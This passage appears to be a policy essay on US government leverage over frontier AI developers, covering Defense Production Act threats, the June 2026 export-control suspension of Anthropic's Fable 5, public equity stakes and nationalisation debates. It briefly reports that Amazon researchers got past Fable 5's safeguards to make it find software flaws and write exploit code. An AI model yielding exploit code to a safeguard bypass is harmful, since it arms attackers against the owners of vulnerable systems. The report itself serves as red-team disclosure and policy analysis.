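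2. It could demand Claude without the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, while Anthropic would call it a product that it sells to nobody. The act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which slightly favours the government.
3. It could demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals. This looks much more like ordering a new product, and the regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

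A company that ignored an order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to intervene. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour. The threat didn't work, and Hegseth turned to the supply chain designation instead.

President Biden had used a milder part of the act to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, so any later order depends on a renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a House bill would extend them by five years but could limit when the president may use the powers Hegseth threatened to invoke.

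### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. News Times (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter of 12 June, threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic let foreign nationals use either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out Americans as well as foreigners.

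The letter gave no reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

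Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability, what evidence he had used, and who would decide when to restore access, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users see only its answers, never its weights or code. The government's best reply is that a rival could use those answers for distillation. Still, under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code does not count as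 an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

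In practice, the commerce secretary had authority over the release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

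The government had some reason to act quickly, because attackers could exploit a serious flaw in a model's safeguards within hours. A pause of a few days to check Amazon's report would have been reasonable. But if models already on sale could do the same things, an 18-day ban did little to stop attackers and took a useful tool away from defenders. Export law was also the wrong way to restrict access, because it depends on who the user is. The letter's terms allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using it.

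Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law. Such a law could require the government to give written reasons, apply the same tests to every developer and hear appeals quickly, while allowing a short pause in emergencies.

### Should the public own shares?

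President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026).

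A 5 per cent stake would let the public share in the profits, which could matter a lot if AI replaces many jobs. But it would give the government little control, since the other shareholders could outvote it. The stake could also make officials less willing to regulate. If a safety delay cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 2 per cent, the government's stake would lose $1 billion. Holding non-voting shares in an independent fund would reduce this conflict of interest, and holding the same percentage of every large developer would give officials less reason to favour one of them.

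### The case for control

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep it from foreign spies. He thought the companies might join the project through something like defence contracts, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He didn't necessarily expect the government to seize the companies.

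His deadline hasn't passed, and he was right that security agencies would become much more involved. They now test frontier models and use them in classified work, and the Pentagon has threatened to compel a developer. But several private companies still compete, choose their own research and sell to the public. Anthropic reportedly has half a dozen engineers working at the NSA, which is far short of a national project. If the government keeps getting most of what it wants without a merger, it has less reason to organise one.

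The safety argument for a single project is that it could slow down without losing to a competitor. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 60 per cent risk of disaster if nobody knows how capable any team is. If four of them are American and merge, two teams are left and the risk falls to zero. But if the merger alarms China and enmity rises to 1, the risk is 50 per cent, only slightly lower than with five teams.

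A single project would also slow down only if its leaders wanted it to. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A project with that purpose might spend less time on safety than the companies do now. Even a careful project might not keep its lead for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that ideas would leak, as they did from the wartime atomic programme, leaving rivals close behind and little time for safety research.

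The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a democratic argument instead. In October, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't be left to a few "oligarchs". He added in November that they should get no compensation, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies (Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*). He had developed the legal side of this argument earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, arguing that if AI is as vital to national security as its developers claim, it is too important to leave to them.

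That is a good argument against letting the owners decide everything, but it doesn't show that the government should own the companies. Ackerman himself conceded that the act may not allow outright nationalisation, and taking the companies without compensation would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Public ownership also wouldn't guarantee democratic control, because a secret project run by the security agencies could be harder for voters to check than a private company, and whoever was president would control it.

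Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose a more practical version in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They want the government to take over the two companies if investors abandon them, so that their models could serve democratic values instead of profit. A failing company would cost much less to buy than a successful one, and its staff would have more reason to welcome the new owner.

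### The case against

The government could take over an AI company's buildings and computers, but it couldn't make the researchers stay. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, argues that no written recipe exists for a leading model. Success depends on a small number of people who know which experiments to trust and how to work together. Many of them are already rich, and California law lets them move to a competitor.

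The article imagines what might happen if the government forced Anthropic to retrain Claude. In this scenario, the retraining takes twice as long as usual, and a few senior researchers leave within a month. Teams have to reorganise, investors get nervous, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the company's debts, demands board seats in return, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

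This scenario is invented, but Meta's experience supports part of it. The company hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet jhallard judged that it still hadn't caught up with the leaders. If the government took over every leading American company, fewer researchers might leave, because they would have fewer places to go. Some would also stay out of patriotism or interest in the work, as physicists did at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. But a classified project would probably exclude many foreign researchers.

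A single project would also depend on fewer ideas. If four companies each have an independent 30 per cent chance of discovering the next important training method, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. To match that chance, a single project would have to be about two and a half times as likely to succeed as any one of the companies.

The risk of theft is a better argument for merging. If each of the four companies has a 10 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen in a year, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one does. A single project with the same security would have a 10 per cent chance. But a successful thief would get all of the country's best work, and a hidden flaw or secret loyalty in the project's model could affect everyone who relied on it.

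Rivals may also respond in kind. The Cairo Review explains that China already steers its AI companies through registration rules, government purchasing and access to computing power, so it has little need to own them. An American takeover would give Beijing a reason to control them more tightly. The article also warns that unpredictable American intervention makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers abroad. A company in Germany that lost access to Fable 5 overnight could have run a Chinese open model on its own machines instead.

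### Is this like the Manhattan Project?

American officials often compare AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The comparison works better for some features than for others:

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owned the main plants, and contractors ran many of them | Private companies own the models and most of the research |
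| Physical materials | Uranium and plutonium, which took huge plants to produce | Chips and electricity, but a finished model can be copied in minutes |
| Secrecy | Strict, though Soviet spies still learned the main ideas | Researchers change employers, and customers can study the products |
| Commercial use | None for the bomb | Huge numbers of customers, whose payments help fund research |

AI most closely resembles nuclear weapons in its need for physical materials. Hatz describes several proposals to control advanced chips the way governments control uranium. But each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model can copy it as many times as they like. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of new models much better than they can recall old ones.

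The biggest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is commercial use. The government could keep the bomb secret without cutting off any customers. A secret AI project would either give up the income and feedback that companies get from customers or keep selling its models and be much less secret.

The comparison still has some use despite these differences. Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons don't depend on the two technologies being similar. One concerns the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A US project meant to secure a permanent lead in AI could raise the same suspicion.

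Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning about giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might harm millions of people. Nationalisation wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because it could move the decision from a chief executive to the president.

The Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to speed up scientific research. The Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with government scientific data, and use them to train scientific models and run AI agents that help with experiments. Private companies can take part as partners. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't nationalise any companies, merge their research or give the department control over what they release.

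### Soft nationalisation

Many analysts expect soft nationalisation, in which the state gains more control over private AI companies through access, contracts and rules without taking ownership. The Cairo Review describes three stages, in which officials first get to see what companies are building, then gain a say over who may use it, and finally make the companies part of military and intelligence work. Full nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

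This course is more likely. All three stages have already begun, though unevenly. The government tests models before release, restricted two of them in June, and runs others on its classified networks. It has done this without buying a company or replacing its researchers. Altman said in March that nationalisation didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", though he wanted a close partnership with governments, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

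The forecast is hard to disprove because almost any new rule or contract can count as soft nationalisation. A better test is whether a company can still release a model that officials want to stop. Anthropic couldn't keep Fable 5 on the market in June. If another company refused a similar request and a court protected it, or if Congress limited the use of private letters, that would be good evidence against the forecast.

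The Cairo Review lists several events that could push the government further toward a takeover: a model with much more dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, heavy military dependence on a few models, or a Chinese breakthrough. Congress would probably have little time to debate a takeover after such an event. Writing limits on emergency control now, including an expiry date and a right of appeal, would make it harder for a temporary measure to become permanent.
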